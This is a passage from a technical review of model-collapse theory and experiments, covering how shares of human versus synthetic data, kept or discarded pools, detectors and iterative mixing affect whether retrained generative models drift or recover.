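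### An estimate that allows almost no synthetic data

Seddik and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion from their token-counting model. They advise that the amount of synthetic data should be exponentially smaller than the amount of real data. Their theorem concerns the loop that reuses the same N real examples in every round and adds n synthetic ones from the latest model, discarding the older synthetic data. They measure stability by the distance between a later model and the first one, adding up the absolute differences in probability over all s tokens in the vocabulary. For small n, the expected distance is below

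(1/N)·√(πn/2)·2.93·s·e^(0.588n),

in every round. The exponential is the reason for the advice: to keep the distance below a chosen limit ε, n can grow only with the logarithm of Nε/s.

For a vocabulary of 65 characters, a million real examples of one context and a limit of 0.1, the bound allows only 8 synthetic examples, so h would have to be above 99.999 per cent. Ten million real examples would allow 12.

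As with the two-thirds threshold, the figure comes from the proof. The frequency of each token behaves like the mean of a bell curve, so the earlier calculation for fixed real data applies. If a token has true probability p, the variance of its frequency around the first model is at most

((1 − h)/(2 − h))·p(1 − p)/N,

which never exceeds p/(2N), however much synthetic data the developer adds. Summing over all tokens gives an expected distance of at most √(s/(2N)). In the example this is 0.006, far below the limit of 0.1, for any n at all. The model of Seddik and colleagues therefore needs no minimum real share once N is large compared with the vocabulary. What it needs is enough human examples for each context, and many contexts in real language are rare.

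Their simulations fit this reading. With 100 real examples per round, increasing the synthetic data left the concentration of the distribution almost unchanged and raised the distance from the first model, as the formula predicts. They also fitted a small GPT-2-style model, which predicts text character by character, to Shakespeare's writing and treated it as the source of "real" text. The predictions of later models drifted steadily away when they trained on synthetic data alone, and stayed close when real data was in the mix. Because the source model had the same design as the later ones, this experiment excluded the errors that arise when a model class doesn't fit human language.

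### Conditions for maximum likelihood in general

Linear regression, bell curves and token counts are all simple enough to solve exactly. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, ask which other models a growing pool protects. Their loop starts with n real examples and adds n synthetic ones per round, and every model maximises the likelihood of the whole pool. They assume that the true distribution belongs to the model class, with parameters θ*, and that three kinds of condition hold:

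- **Regularity.** Different parameters give different distributions, all models in the class can produce the same set of examples, and θ* does not lie on the edge of the allowed parameters.
- **Smoothness.** The logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to an example changes smoothly with the parameters. Near θ*, its second and third derivatives are bounded and very large gradients are rare.
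- **Curvature.** Near θ*, the Fisher information is above some positive minimum λ₀ in every direction, so the data can distinguish θ* from its neighbours.

Under these conditions, the distance between the T-th model and θ* is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

C·√(log(4d/δ)/n),

where d is the number of parameters and C depends on the constants in the assumptions. T does not appear in the bound, and neither does the real share. The guarantee does require n to be at least a constant times (log T + 1)²·log²(7dT/δ). With 1,000 parameters and δ = 0.01, going from 10 rounds to 1,000 raises the required batch size about tenfold, while the real share falls a hundredfold.

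An earlier paper, *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, fixed the number of retraining rounds and then let the sample size go to infinity. This kept the human share of the pool constant, so the result couldn't show what happens as that share vanishes. Barzilai and Shamir's bound holds for finite samples and covers this case. It shows not only that the error stays bounded, but also that the model recovers the true distribution as the number of human examples and the size of the synthetic batches grow together.

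The proof generalises the regression argument. Each retraining shifts the parameters by about 1/(t + 1) times the gradient of the newest batch. Because the newest batch comes from the current model, this gradient averages zero, and the shifts behave like independent random steps whose variances fall as 1/(t + 1)². As before, the variances sum to at most a constant times π²/6. A second term remains because the curvature of the loss also varies with the data. Barzilai and Shamir show by induction that this term stays small as long as all earlier models were close to θ*. The minimum batch size comes from this step.

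The theorem's mild dependence on d is somewhat misleading for large networks. The curvature condition makes the expected squared length of the gradient at least dλ₀, so the constant that limits the gradients must grow at least as fast as √d. C and the minimum batch size both depend on that constant. The theorem doesn't give a usable number of human examples for a model with billions of parameters.

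### Collapse with half the data still human

Barzilai and Shamir also show that keeping the human data is not enough by itself. They construct a model class for which maximum likelihood works well on real data but fails as soon as the pool contains one synthetic batch, even though half of the pool is still human.

The true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. The models have two parameters, a and μ, and generate numbers from the mixture

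½·U(0, 1) + ((1 − a)/2)·U(0, 1 − 2a) + (a/4)·U(2, 3) + (a/4)·U(μ, μ + f(a)),

where U(x, y) is the uniform distribution between x and y, and μ lies between 2 and 3. The function f(a) falls extremely fast as a grows, so the last component becomes a narrow, very tall spike. At a = 0 the mixture is exactly the true distribution.

1. The first model sees n real numbers, all between 0 and 1. The best fit sets a to half the gap between 1 and the largest of them, or about 1/(2n). This is an excellent model, and for large n almost indistinguishable from the truth.
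2. It places about 1/(4n) of its probability between 2 and 3, where no real number can fall. Among its n synthetic examples, at least one lands there in about one run in five.
3. The second model trains on the n real and n synthetic numbers. It can place its spike on the stray number and make the spike taller by raising a. The gain in likelihood at that one point outweighs the loss on all the others, so a becomes large and the model ends up far from the truth.

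In this example, Barzilai and Shamir choose f to suit the sample size, so the result might seem to depend on that choice. Their second construction uses one model class for every n. Stray examples move step by step into regions further from the truth until adding a spike there improves the fit. With high probability, the model eventually differs from the truth by at least 3/8 in total variation distance, a scale on which 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. The number of rounds before this happens can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the logarithm of n. At that rate, going from a thousand human examples per batch to a billion raises the guaranteed upper limit on that number by a factor of only about 1.6. For such a class, neither the number of human examples nor any realistic share of them keeps repeated retraining stable for long.

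Barzilai and Shamir trace the failure mainly to a lack of smoothness. In both constructions, a tiny change in the parameters can produce a huge change in the model, and they doubt that a counterexample exists without this property. The first example also breaks a regularity condition, because only models with *a* above zero can produce numbers between 2 and 3. A standard language model avoids this second problem because its final layer gives every token a probability above zero. Barzilai and Shamir argue that neural networks also satisfy the smoothness conditions, at least approximately, especially if training penalises large weights.

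The curvature condition is harder to defend because many networks have directions in which the parameters can change without affecting the output. The stability theorem of Bertrand and colleagues has the same problem. The assumption that the class contains the true distribution is also doubtful for human language. When that assumption fails, errors can build up even with unlimited human examples. For example, kernel density estimation with a fixed width adds a little extra spread in every round, which accumulates in the pool.

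## Fresh human data in every round, in a shrinking share

Adding model outputs to a single human dataset keeps the error bounded but never removes it, because the outputs contain no new information about the true distribution. Two papers from 2026 study retraining with new human data in every round and derive the same condition for the error to disappear, one for next-token prediction with unlimited samples and the other for bell curves with finite samples. Any fixed share of human data above zero satisfies the condition, and so do some shares that shrink towards zero. However, the condition guarantees only that the error eventually disappears. When less than half of the new data is human, progress can be so slow that the guarantee has little practical value.

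### Next-token prediction with unlimited data

A language model gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the context, the text that comes before it. Hardt considers a loop that trains each model on a mixture of fresh human text and the latest model's output, then discards both. For a given context, let P* be the distribution of next tokens in human text and P(t) the model's distribution in round t. The training data for the next round then has the distribution

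Q(t) = h·P* + (1 − h)·P(t).

Training minimises the cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the population limit, the best model reproduces the frequencies in its training data, so P(t+1) = Q(t). Subtracting P* from both sides gives

P(t+1) − P* = (1 − h)·(P(t) − P*).

Each round multiplies the distance to the human distribution by the synthetic share of the training data. With a human share of h = 10 per cent, the loop removes 90 per cent of the initial error in 22 rounds. With 1 per cent, this takes about 230 rounds.

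The same factor, 1 − h, governs the stability theorem of Bertrand and colleagues when the model class contains the true distribution. Their theorem holds only near the best model, but Hardt's result holds from any starting point because his model can represent every possible distribution over next tokens, including every mixture of human text and its own output. His model can therefore always make a small correction, unlike the model in Bakshi and Chakraborty's example, which had only two bell curves to choose from.

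Like the theorem of Bertrand and colleagues, this result is about recovery, in this case from a first model trained on a contaminated or unrepresentative corpus.

The calculation also applies to each context separately, using the human share of the text in that context. Suppose human text makes up 10 per cent of the data overall but only 1 per cent of the text about some local custom, because few people write about it and chatbots often answer questions about it. Correcting the model's predictions about that custom then takes about 230 rounds, ten times as many as for an average topic.

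### Shares that shrink from round to round

If the share of human data changes from round to round, the fraction of the initial error that remains is the product of the synthetic shares so far. Hardt proves that this product goes to zero exactly when the human shares add up to infinity or at least one round uses only human data.

Suppose the share of human data in successive rounds is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. After T rounds, the fraction of the initial error that remains is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1), which goes to zero. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the product tends to 1/2, so half the initial error remains. If every round uses the same batch size, the sum of the shares is the total amount of fresh human data, measured in batches. In the second case, this total stays below two-thirds of a batch.

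This conclusion depends on the population limit. With batches of a fixed size n, every round adds sampling error, and a shrinking share of human data corrects less and less of it. For the mean of a bell curve whose spread stays at its true value, a share of 1/t makes the expected squared error grow by about a third of σ²/n per round, which is slower than with no human data but still without limit. A loop that discards its old data can therefore stay stable with a shrinking share only if its batches grow, as they do in Bakshi and Chakraborty's theorem.

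### Keeping the old data

Hardt also analyses a pool that keeps everything. The current model already matches the distribution of the pool, so adding its output changes nothing. Only the fresh human text moves the pool, in proportion to its share of the enlarged total:

P(t+1) − P* = (1 − r/N)·(P(t) − P*),

where r is the number of new human examples and N is the size of the pool after the addition. The error disappears exactly when the fractions r/N add up to infinity. With equal batches and a fixed share h, the fraction in round t is about h/t, and the error falls in proportion to t^(−h).

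This is far slower than when the developer discards the old data. The table gives the approximate number of rounds needed to remove 90 per cent of the first model's error in the population limit, for a pool that starts with one batch.

| Real share of each new batch | Old data discarded | Old data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 130 |
| 25% | 8 | 14,000 |
| 10% | 22 | 15 billion |
| 1% | 230 | 10^100 |

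The pool recovers slowly because it keeps the data that caused the error, but it protects against sampling error. With 10 per cent fresh human data, the squared error of a bell-curve loop rises to about five times that of a first model trained on one real batch if old batches are discarded, and to no more than twice that level in a growing pool. Keeping the first corpus therefore helps if it was good, but a developer whose first corpus was badly skewed would recover faster by discarding it.

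Equal batches also slow the decline of the fractions r/N, because the pool then grows only in proportion to the number of rounds. If people contribute the same amount of text every round while models produce more each time, the fractions can shrink too fast to remove the initial error. For example, if the synthetic batches grow in proportion to t, the pool grows in proportion to t² and the fractions add up to a finite number. Some of the initial error then never disappears, even though the total amount of human text grows without limit.

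### Finite samples without labels

Turgeman and Tirer reach the same condition without assuming unlimited data. They start with n real examples from a bell curve in any number of dimensions. Each later round adds m examples, each drawn from the true distribution with probability h and from the latest model otherwise. The next model takes its mean and covariance (the spread in each direction and how the directions vary together) from the whole pool. All examples count equally, so nobody needs to know which ones are real, but this rules out the separate weighting that leads to the golden ratio.

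In one dimension, let V(t) be the expected squared error of the mean. Leaving out a small term that arises because the fitted variance is slightly too low,

V(t+1) ≈ (1 − h·m/N)²·V(t) + σ²·m/N².

The factor on the left is Hardt's, squared because V is a squared error. The last term is the sampling error that the new batch adds. As in a pool without fresh data, these additions sum to at most σ²/n over all rounds. Every later round also shrinks the accumulated error. The error therefore goes to zero exactly when the corrections h·m/N sum to infinity.

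Turgeman and Tirer prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for stability in the strictest sense, which is recovery of the true distribution. They also prove that the mean, the covariance and the whole fitted distribution either all converge to the truth or all fail to.

When all batches are the same size, m/N is about 1/t in round t, so the sum over all rounds of the real-data share divided by t must be infinite. Turgeman and Tirer give four examples of shrinking shares, listed here with the share each one reaches after a given number of rounds.

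| Real share in round t | Round 100 | Round 10,000 | Round 1,000,000 | Recovers the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% | no |
| 1/√t | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | no |
| 1/ln(t + 2) | 22% | 11% | 7% | yes |
| 1/ln ln(t + 16) | 64% | 45% | 38% | yes |

The shares that allow recovery shrink very slowly, and recovery is still slow. With a share of 1/ln(t + 2), the squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/(ln t)², so going from round 100 to round 1,000,000 reduces it about ninefold. A share of 1/√t fails even though the total amount of human data grows without limit, because the pool grows too fast for that data to have enough effect. In the loop that discards old data, the same share would be enough in the population limit.

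Turgeman and Tirer simulated all four cases, along with fifteen fixed shares, in four dimensions. The pool started with 20 real examples and grew by 10 per round for 100,000 rounds. The results matched the theorem's predictions. But a developer who trains a few dozen generations of a model could not tell the two kinds of shrinking share apart, and the speed of recovery matters much more for them.

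### The change of speed at one half

For a fixed share and equal batches, Turgeman and Tirer derive how quickly the squared error of the mean falls as the pool size N grows. Old error shrinks in proportion to N^(−2h), the square of Hardt's t^(−h). The error from limited samples cannot fall faster than 1/N, the rate for purely real data. The total squared error falls at the slower of these two rates, which are equal at h = 1/2.

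| Real share of each new batch | Squared error proportional to | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| above 50% | 1/N | 2 times as much |
| 50% | (ln N)/N | slightly more than 2 times |
| 25% | 1/N^0.5 | 4 times |
| 10% | 1/N^0.2 | 32 times |
| 5% | 1/N^0.1 | about 1,000 times |
| 1% | 1/N^0.02 | about 10^15 times |

When human data makes up more than half of the training data, synthetic data raises the error by a constant factor but doesn't change how quickly the error falls as data is added. Below one half, each doubling of the data reduces the error by less. The change is gradual, and at 49 per cent the error still falls almost as fast as with real data alone. One half is not a threshold for stability, since a loop with 10 per cent human data also converges.

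When most of each batch is synthetic, the error can rise before it falls, and the model may do badly for a long time. In the simulated setting, this happens if the real share, h, is below about 35 per cent. The error peaks 25 per cent above its starting value at h = 10 per cent and 62 per cent above it at h = 1 per cent. Iterating the paper's recursion at h = 10 per cent shows that the model matches the first one's accuracy again only after nearly 60 rounds, when the pool is almost 30 times its original size.

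If the pool grows faster, the loop needs fewer rounds to reduce its error by a given amount, but no less data. Suppose the pool triples in each round, as the Llama training sets roughly did from one generation to the next. In the population limit, a loop with 10 per cent human data then takes 34 rounds to remove 90 per cent of its initial error, by which time the pool is more than 10^16 times its original size.

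### A test with diffusion models

Turgeman and Tirer also ran the loop with a diffusion model on CIFAR-10. The first model trained on 5,000 real photographs. Each of the next eight rounds added 5,000 images, a fixed fraction of them new photographs and the rest generated by the latest model, until the pool held 45,000. The researchers trained for a fixed number of steps rather than a fixed number of passes through the data, and trained longer when a model was still improving. They measured FID against 10,000 test photographs not used for training or for choosing between models.

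The first model had an FID of 33.8. The table compares each final model with one trained only on the real photographs in its pool, to show what detecting and removing every synthetic picture would achieve.

| Real share of each new batch | Real photographs in the final pool | FID, whole pool | FID, real photographs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45,000 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 75% | 35,000 | 13.5 | 10.3 |
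| 25% | 15,000 | above 27 | 13.8 |
| 0 | 5,000 | 39.7 | 33.8 |

These results mostly agree with the theory. Every loop with fresh photographs improved on the first model, and the loop without them got worse by smaller and smaller steps. The synthetic pictures worsened FID by about 3 points when 75 per cent of the pictures were real, and by more than 13 when 25 per cent were.

In the loop at 25 per cent, FID had fallen by 6.8 points to about 27 by the third round, but it ended no lower six rounds later, although the pool tripled and the number of real photographs doubled. The theory instead predicts that the error keeps falling. Turgeman and Tirer acknowledge this gap and suggest that their simple training strategy and small model may be responsible.

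The models were trained from scratch in every round, except in the loop with 25 per cent human data, where training continued from the previous model with a lower learning rate from the fourth round on. That loop stopped improving when the method changed, so the cause is hard to identify. The experiment also used a single random seed. It supports the ranking of the shares, but not the claim that a loop with 25 per cent human data continues to improve.

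### What detecting synthetic data would gain

When real data is the majority of each batch, removing the synthetic examples improves the bell-curve estimate by at most a constant factor, however much data the developer collects, but when real data is the minority, the gain grows without limit as the developer collects more. In the simulated setting with h = 10 per cent, a model trained on a pool of a million examples, about 100,000 of them real, is only as accurate as one trained on about 85 real examples. With perfect detection, the developer could use all 100,000, a gain of about a thousandfold. At very low real shares the gain falls again, because little data is left after the synthetic examples are removed.

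An imperfect detector can still raise the share of human data. Suppose a detector correctly labels 95 per cent of human texts and 95 per cent of synthetic texts, and the developer keeps only what it labels human. If 10 per cent of the original data is human, the share rises to 68 per cent. At 86 per cent accuracy it rises to 41 per cent, which is close to the range where synthetic data worsens results by only a constant factor. If only 1 per cent of the original data is human, the same detectors raise the share to 16 and 6 per cent respectively. Most of the kept text is then still synthetic, because the original data contains so much more synthetic text to mislabel.

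Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos tested detection on language models in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, which the Turgeman and Tirer paper cites as empirical support. Their detector is a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT, a language model that reads text but doesn't generate it. They trained it on most of a collection of about 450,000 texts by people and 27 language models, and kept the rest for validation and testing. It correctly classified 95 per cent of similar texts and 86 per cent of texts from unfamiliar sources, half of which GPT-4 wrote.

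Drayson and colleagues drew a new training set at random from the pool, weighting each text by its detector score instead of deleting the texts that looked synthetic. If the detector gives a text a probability q of being synthetic, the text's weight is (1 − q)^b, with b about 7.5. A text with a q of 0.5 therefore has about half a per cent of the weight of a text with a q of 0. No text could appear more than ten times.

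They compared this method with training on the whole pool, for GPT-2 and SmolLM2, over nine rounds. In the setting with equal parts of human text, output from the latest model and output from earlier models (h = 1/3), GPT-2's perplexity rose from 29.3 to 31.8 without the detector, but only to 29.7 with it. SmolLM2's perplexity rose from 13.4 to 14.0 without the detector and to 13.6 with it.

The detector lowered the final perplexity in all twelve such comparisons, by between 1.5 and 7.4 per cent in eleven of them. In the remaining comparison, GPT-2 with faithful sampling and half human text, it lowered perplexity by 26 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the smaller reductions for the same model when less of its text was human. In the other cases, the detector helped more at h = 1/3 than at h = 1/2, which fits the prediction that detection becomes more useful as the human share falls.

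Unlike the theory, the test used the same human text, WikiText-2, in every round. The paper reports that, at h = 1/2, the method beat training on the human text alone. But the method draws 1.5 times as many texts as the pool holds, which here is three times the number of human texts, so some of that advantage may come from longer training.

Detection is also less dependable outside the laboratory. Doughman, Afzal and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text*, recommend that researchers consider writing style and reading difficulty. Stowe and Patil (2026), in *Spotlights and Blindspots*, find that reported accuracy depends on methodological choices that evaluators often overlook. A detector that mistakes one style of human writing for machine text would remove the work of people who write that way from the training data, whatever its effect on average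 perplexity.

### The premises

Both convergence results assume that the model can match its training data exactly. Real networks can't, because of their architecture, incomplete optimisation or approximate sampling. If every fit adds the same small error b, the errors in a loop that discards its old data accumulate to b/h, where h is the real share, as in the finite-data theorem of Bertrand and colleagues. A growing pool with the same fixed share of fresh data tends to the same value. The error is 4 times b at a real share of 25 per cent, 10 times at 10 per cent and 100 times at 1 per cent, provided b/h is small enough for this simple sum to hold. More data doesn't reduce it. A fixed error could also explain why the diffusion model stopped improving at 25 per cent. Errors that vary in direction from round to round do less harm, because they partly cancel.

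Faithful sampling is another premise, and it strongly affected the results in the experiments of Drayson and colleagues. After nine rounds without human data, SmolLM2 ended with a perplexity of 14.8 under faithful sampling, 23.7 under slightly more conservative sampling (a temperature of 0.9), and about 90 when the model always chose the most probable token. GPT-2 did better at the lower temperature, ending at 44.6 compared with 58.6 under faithful sampling. The older model probably gives too much probability to incoherent continuations, so faithful sampling copies its mistakes as well as its knowledge. The bell-curve theory does not include such mistakes, so in it faithful sampling is the safe choice. Selecting among finished outputs also breaks the premise, and the loop then converges to something other than the human distribution.

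The results also require the fresh data to come from people. If some of it is output from the loop's own latest model, the human share is lower than the developer thinks, but the loop still converges. Output from an unrelated model does more damage. If a fraction c of the supposedly human data comes from a model with the distribution Q, the loop converges to (1 − c)·P* + c·Q, whatever the value of h. For example, if c is 20 per cent and the other model never expresses a view that 1 per cent of people hold, that view's share falls to 0.8 per cent.

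Finally, the human distribution must stay the same. Hardt shows for retraining in general that a loop can forget its starting point even in a changing environment, although it need not settle on a single stable model. If human writing shifts by a constant amount in each round, a loop that discards its old data stays 1/h rounds behind, or ten rounds at h = 10 per cent. With equal batches, a growing pool keeps falling further behind, and at h = 10 per cent it follows only about 9 per cent of the total shift. Even a pool of purely human data follows only half, because it gives old text as much weight as new text. The theorems leave out this drawback of keeping all the data, which matters for subjects on which opinion changes.

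### Several models that learn from one another

Much of the synthetic text on the web comes from other developers' models. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) extends the stability theorem of Bertrand and colleagues to this case. Each model trains on its own human data and on a mixture of outputs from several models. The entry w(i, j) of a matrix W is the fraction of model i's synthetic data that comes from model j, so each row sums to 1.

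Every model also has an amplification factor, an upper bound on how strongly an error in its synthetic data affects its next version. The factor grows with the synthetic-to-real ratio. Multiplying each row of W by the corresponding factor gives a new matrix, and a system that starts near a fixed point converges to it if the spectral radius of that matrix is below 1. As in the original theorem, this holds only in the population limit and near the fixed point, and Wei and colleagues assume that such a point exists.

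The condition reduces to a familiar one when all the models are identical, share one human distribution and can represent it exactly. Each amplification factor is then 1 − h. The rows of W sum to 1, so its spectral radius is 1 and the spectral radius of the product is 1 − h. Any positive share of human data is therefore enough to meet the condition, no matter which models learn from which.

Wei and colleagues also give a simpler condition that uses the norm of W instead of its spectral radius, and it can be much stricter. If all the models take their synthetic data from one dominant model, the norm of W is the square root of the number of models. For identical models, the simpler condition then requires a real share above 50 per cent with four models and above 90 per cent with a hundred. Like the two-thirds threshold for a single model, these figures come from the method of proof, so Wei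 and colleagues describe the condition as potentially conservative.

The point the models converge to can be a bigger problem than instability. If they have different human data, each one's best fit to its own data is generally no longer a fixed point. When two models can represent any distribution and each gets all its synthetic data from the other, the difference between them settles, in the population limit, at h/(2 − h) times the difference between their human sources. For example, if 80 per cent of the people behind one model accept some claim and 20 per cent of those behind the other do, the models end up expressing it 60 and 40 per cent of the time at h = 1/2, and about 52 and 48 per cent at h = 10 per cent. The pair is stable in both cases, but neither model represents the people who supplied its data.

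Wei and colleagues prove a general upper limit on how much variation remains between models. When the models influence each other, the limit falls as the share of synthetic data rises and as the models become more densely connected. Groups of models that exchange little data keep more of their differences.

They tested these predictions on CIFAR-10 with four pretrained image generators, fine-tuning each on 10,000 pictures per round. When all four had the same real photographs, FID worsened as the synthetic share rose, under every pattern of connections. When each had photographs of different classes, the outputs generally became more alike with larger synthetic shares and denser connections. The outputs of isolated models instead moved apart as the models deteriorated, so greater variation between models is not always a good sign. The CIFAR-10 results come from single runs, and the differences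 between the models were in the objects they had seen, such as cats or ships.

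## When a small synthetic share stops more data from helping

With fresh human data in every round, a loop can recover the human distribution at any fixed real share, however small. *Strong Model Collapse*, which Elvis Dohmatob and three co-authors presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, finds that a constant synthetic share as small as one example in a thousand can stop a model from improving, however much data the developer adds. The two results are compatible because they assume different sources of synthetic data. In a retraining loop, each new model generates new synthetic data, so the source improves along with the model, while in *Strong Model Collapse* the source and its error stay fixed.

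### One round of mixing

*Strong Model Collapse* defines collapse as a departure from the scaling laws, in which test error stops falling as the training set grows. Under this definition, even a very accurate model can count as collapsed if more data no longer improves it. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) had already framed collapse this way in *A Tale of Tails*, and tested the idea with a transformer (the network design behind current language models) on an arithmetic task and with text generation by Meta's Llama 2.

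The main theorem concerns linear regression with d coefficients. The real examples follow the true coefficients, plus noise of variance σ². The synthetic examples have the same kind of inputs, but their responses follow coefficients that differ slightly from the true ones, by a fixed error δ. The quality of the synthetic source is measured by c², the average squared difference between its answers and the true ones before noise, so a perfect source has c² = 0. The developer pools n examples, a fraction h of them real, and fits one model. The test error is the average squared difference between the model's predictions and the true answers.

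With plenty of data, the fitted coefficients are the average of the two sets, weighted by their shares. The model therefore keeps a fraction 1 − h of the source's error δ, which adds (1 − h)²c² to the squared error. Together with the usual sampling error, this gives

test error ≈ σ²d/n + (1 − h)²c².

The sampling error σ²d/n falls towards zero as the dataset grows. The other term doesn't contain n, so it sets a floor that more data can't lower. The full formula has a further term, which also goes to zero as the number of examples per coefficient grows. The table shows the floor for several synthetic shares, and the number of examples per coefficient at which the sampling error equals that floor when σ² = c².

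| Synthetic share | Real share h | Floor, in units of c² | Examples per coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1% | 99% | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |

The claim about one example in a thousand is therefore correct, but the floor at that share is a millionth of c². A developer with 30 examples per coefficient would see the error rise by only about 0.1 per cent. The error reaches the floor sooner when the data is less noisy. If σ² is a hundredth of c², every number in the last column is a hundred times smaller. The abstract of an October 2024 preprint gave the critical share as 1 per cent, and the published version lowered it to 0.1 per cent. The formula gives a floor for every synthetic share above zero, so neither figure is a threshold.

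The error floor scales with the square of the synthetic share, so a detector that removes nine-tenths of the synthetic examples lowers the floor about a hundredfold. For the model to keep improving at the normal rate, the floor has to fall as fast as the sampling error, which requires the synthetic share to shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The number of synthetic examples can still grow in proportion to √n.

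### Tests on digits and children's stories

The researchers also trained two-layer networks on the MNIST digits, using synthetic labels from another two-layer network. They tried synthetic shares from 0.1 to 90 per cent, with five runs each. One network had 2,000 hidden units and learned all its weights, while the other had 100,000 and learned only its last layer. As the synthetic share rose, the error fell more slowly with additional data and eventually levelled off. The researchers report that the collapse subsided only as the share approached zero. These results support the general pattern but are weaker evidence about the smallest share, because at 0.1 per cent a set of 10,000 digits contains only ten synthetic examples.

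For language they used GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, and BabiStories, a set of 2.2 million simple stories. They trained one model on the stories and had it write new ones from the same prompts, sampling faithfully and filtering out stories with unwanted symbols. They then trained other models on mixtures with synthetic shares from zero to 100 per cent, using up to about 4 billion tokens. Even moderate amounts of synthetic data delayed the improvement from more data. The researchers expect performance to level off eventually, or at least to improve very slowly, but do not report a plateau in this experiment.

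The "real" stories were themselves written by a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. Token counts may also be a poor measure of the amount of data, because the longer runs probably repeated the original collection. A window of 512 tokens typically holds one to three stories, so that collection contains roughly a billion tokens at most. Repeated stories don't lower the sampling error the way new ones would. The experiment therefore shows that synthetic text slows learning, but the evidence that one synthetic text in a thousand stops it comes from the regression formula.

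### The effect of model size

To study network size, the researchers used a simplified neural network that computes m fixed random combinations of its inputs and learns one weight for each, so a larger m means a larger network. Its error consists of the usual bias and variance plus a term that depends on the synthetic source. All three become infinite at the interpolation threshold, where m equals the number of examples and the network can only just fit them all.

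Below the threshold, a poor source generally harms larger networks more, because a small network can represent only part of any pattern and so copies less of the source's error. Well above the threshold, larger networks are more robust, but some extra error remains. This error is roughly proportional to the synthetic share rather than to its square, so a small share does relatively more harm.

The researchers compared networks of different sizes using 500 examples, of which 50, 200 or 400 were synthetic. With 50 synthetic examples, the largest networks did best if the source was good, and medium-sized networks did best if it was poor. With 200 or 400, medium-sized networks were generally best. Very small networks were never best, since they did badly even on purely real data.

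A test with GPT-2 models of 12, 18 and 24 layers gave a similar reversal. The deeper models had lower loss up to about 10 billion training tokens, and the shallower ones did better beyond 30 billion. But all the models trained on synthetic stories alone, so the test can't show how the required real share changes with model size. The synthetic collection was ten times as large as the original, or about 11 billion tokens at most, so the models must have trained on many stories several times by the time the order reversed. Overfitting, which larger models are more prone to, could explain part of the result.

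### Weighting

A developer who knows which examples are synthetic could give them less weight. The researchers tested this for a single round and concluded that the best weight on the synthetic data tends to zero as the dataset grows. (The formula printed in the paper's appendix tends to 1 instead, because it confuses the weights of the two groups, but the text and the simulations agree on zero.)

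The inverse-error argument behind the golden ratio shows why. The real examples give an estimate with error a = σ²d/n₁, where n₁ is their number. The n₂ synthetic ones give an estimate with error b + c², where b = σ²d/n₂. The best weight on the synthetic data is

1 − w = a/(a + b + c²).

As both datasets grow, a and b shrink but c² doesn't, so the best weight on the synthetic data goes to zero. Suppose σ² = 1, c² = 0.1, and there are 100 coefficients and 10,000 examples of each type. The best weight is then about 8 per cent, and it lowers the error by 8 per cent compared with using the real data alone. With a hundred times as much data, both figures fall to 0.1 per cent.

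The golden-ratio weight leaves 38 per cent on synthetic data at any dataset size because every round of the loop retrains the model that generates the synthetic data. Larger batches reduce that model's error as fast as they reduce the error of the real batch, so the balance between the two stays the same.

### Iterative mixing

The researchers also tried iterative mixing, a procedure inspired by the work of Ferbach and colleagues. The developer fits a model to the mixture, replaces the synthetic responses with new ones from that model, and fits again. Each round applies the regression formula to a better source, so

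c²(t+1) = σ²d/n + (1 − h)²·c²(t).

The original source's error is multiplied by (1 − h)² each round, and the test error settles at σ²d/n divided by 1 − (1 − h)². That limit is a constant multiple of the error with only real data, so the model again improves with more data at the normal rate. The table gives the test error for h = 1/2, with σ² = 1 and a source that starts at c² = 1.

| Examples per coefficient | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | All data real |
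|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.0011 | 0.00013 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.00098 | 0.0000023 | 0.000001 |

After one round, a ten-thousandfold increase in data hardly changes the error, which is the effect *Strong Model Collapse* describes. Each further round lowers that error floor fourfold. The same formula gives both this result and the convergence theorems. *Strong Model Collapse* fixes the number of rounds at one and lets the dataset grow, while the theorems let the number of rounds grow. The number of rounds needed to reduce the original source's contribution to the level of the sampling error rises only with the logarithm of n/d, the number of examples per coefficient. When n/d is 100, it equals the number of rounds Hardt's loop needs to remove 90 per cent of its initial error.

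In the researchers' simulation, with h = 1/2 and five rounds, iterative mixing recovered the normal rate of improvement but consistently did worse than training on the real half alone. They conclude that the method mostly neutralises the synthetic data and relies on the real data. When the source was good from the start, a single round of mixing did better than repeated rounds, because each further round adds sampling error.

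The paper's formula implies a better result for iterative mixing. At h = 1/2 the error settles at 1.33σ²d/n, compared with 2σ²d/n for the real half alone. However, the formula assumes that the real examples in each round are independent of the current model, which is true only if they are new. If the simulation reused one real dataset, the earlier bell-curve calculation for fixed real data suggests an error 1.33 times that of the real half, which would fit the reported result. The description of the experiment doesn't make clear whether the real examples were new each round or reused.

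Iterative mixing also requires the developer to track which examples are synthetic and to collect real data at least as fast as synthetic data accumulates. If the real share is close to zero, the error rises by σ²d/n each round and the source's original error does not shrink.

Old machine-written text on the web is a fixed source in this sense, because a developer who collects it can't use a newer model to rewrite it. In a retraining loop, it acts like the output of an unrelated model mixed into the human data and shifts the point the loop converges to.

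### Recursive stability

The regression formula depends on the source's error but hardly at all on the kind of model. In *A Theoretical Perspective*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) aim to account for the model's architecture. Their loop reuses one real dataset. In each training set of n examples, a fraction h comes from that dataset and the rest are generated by the latest model.

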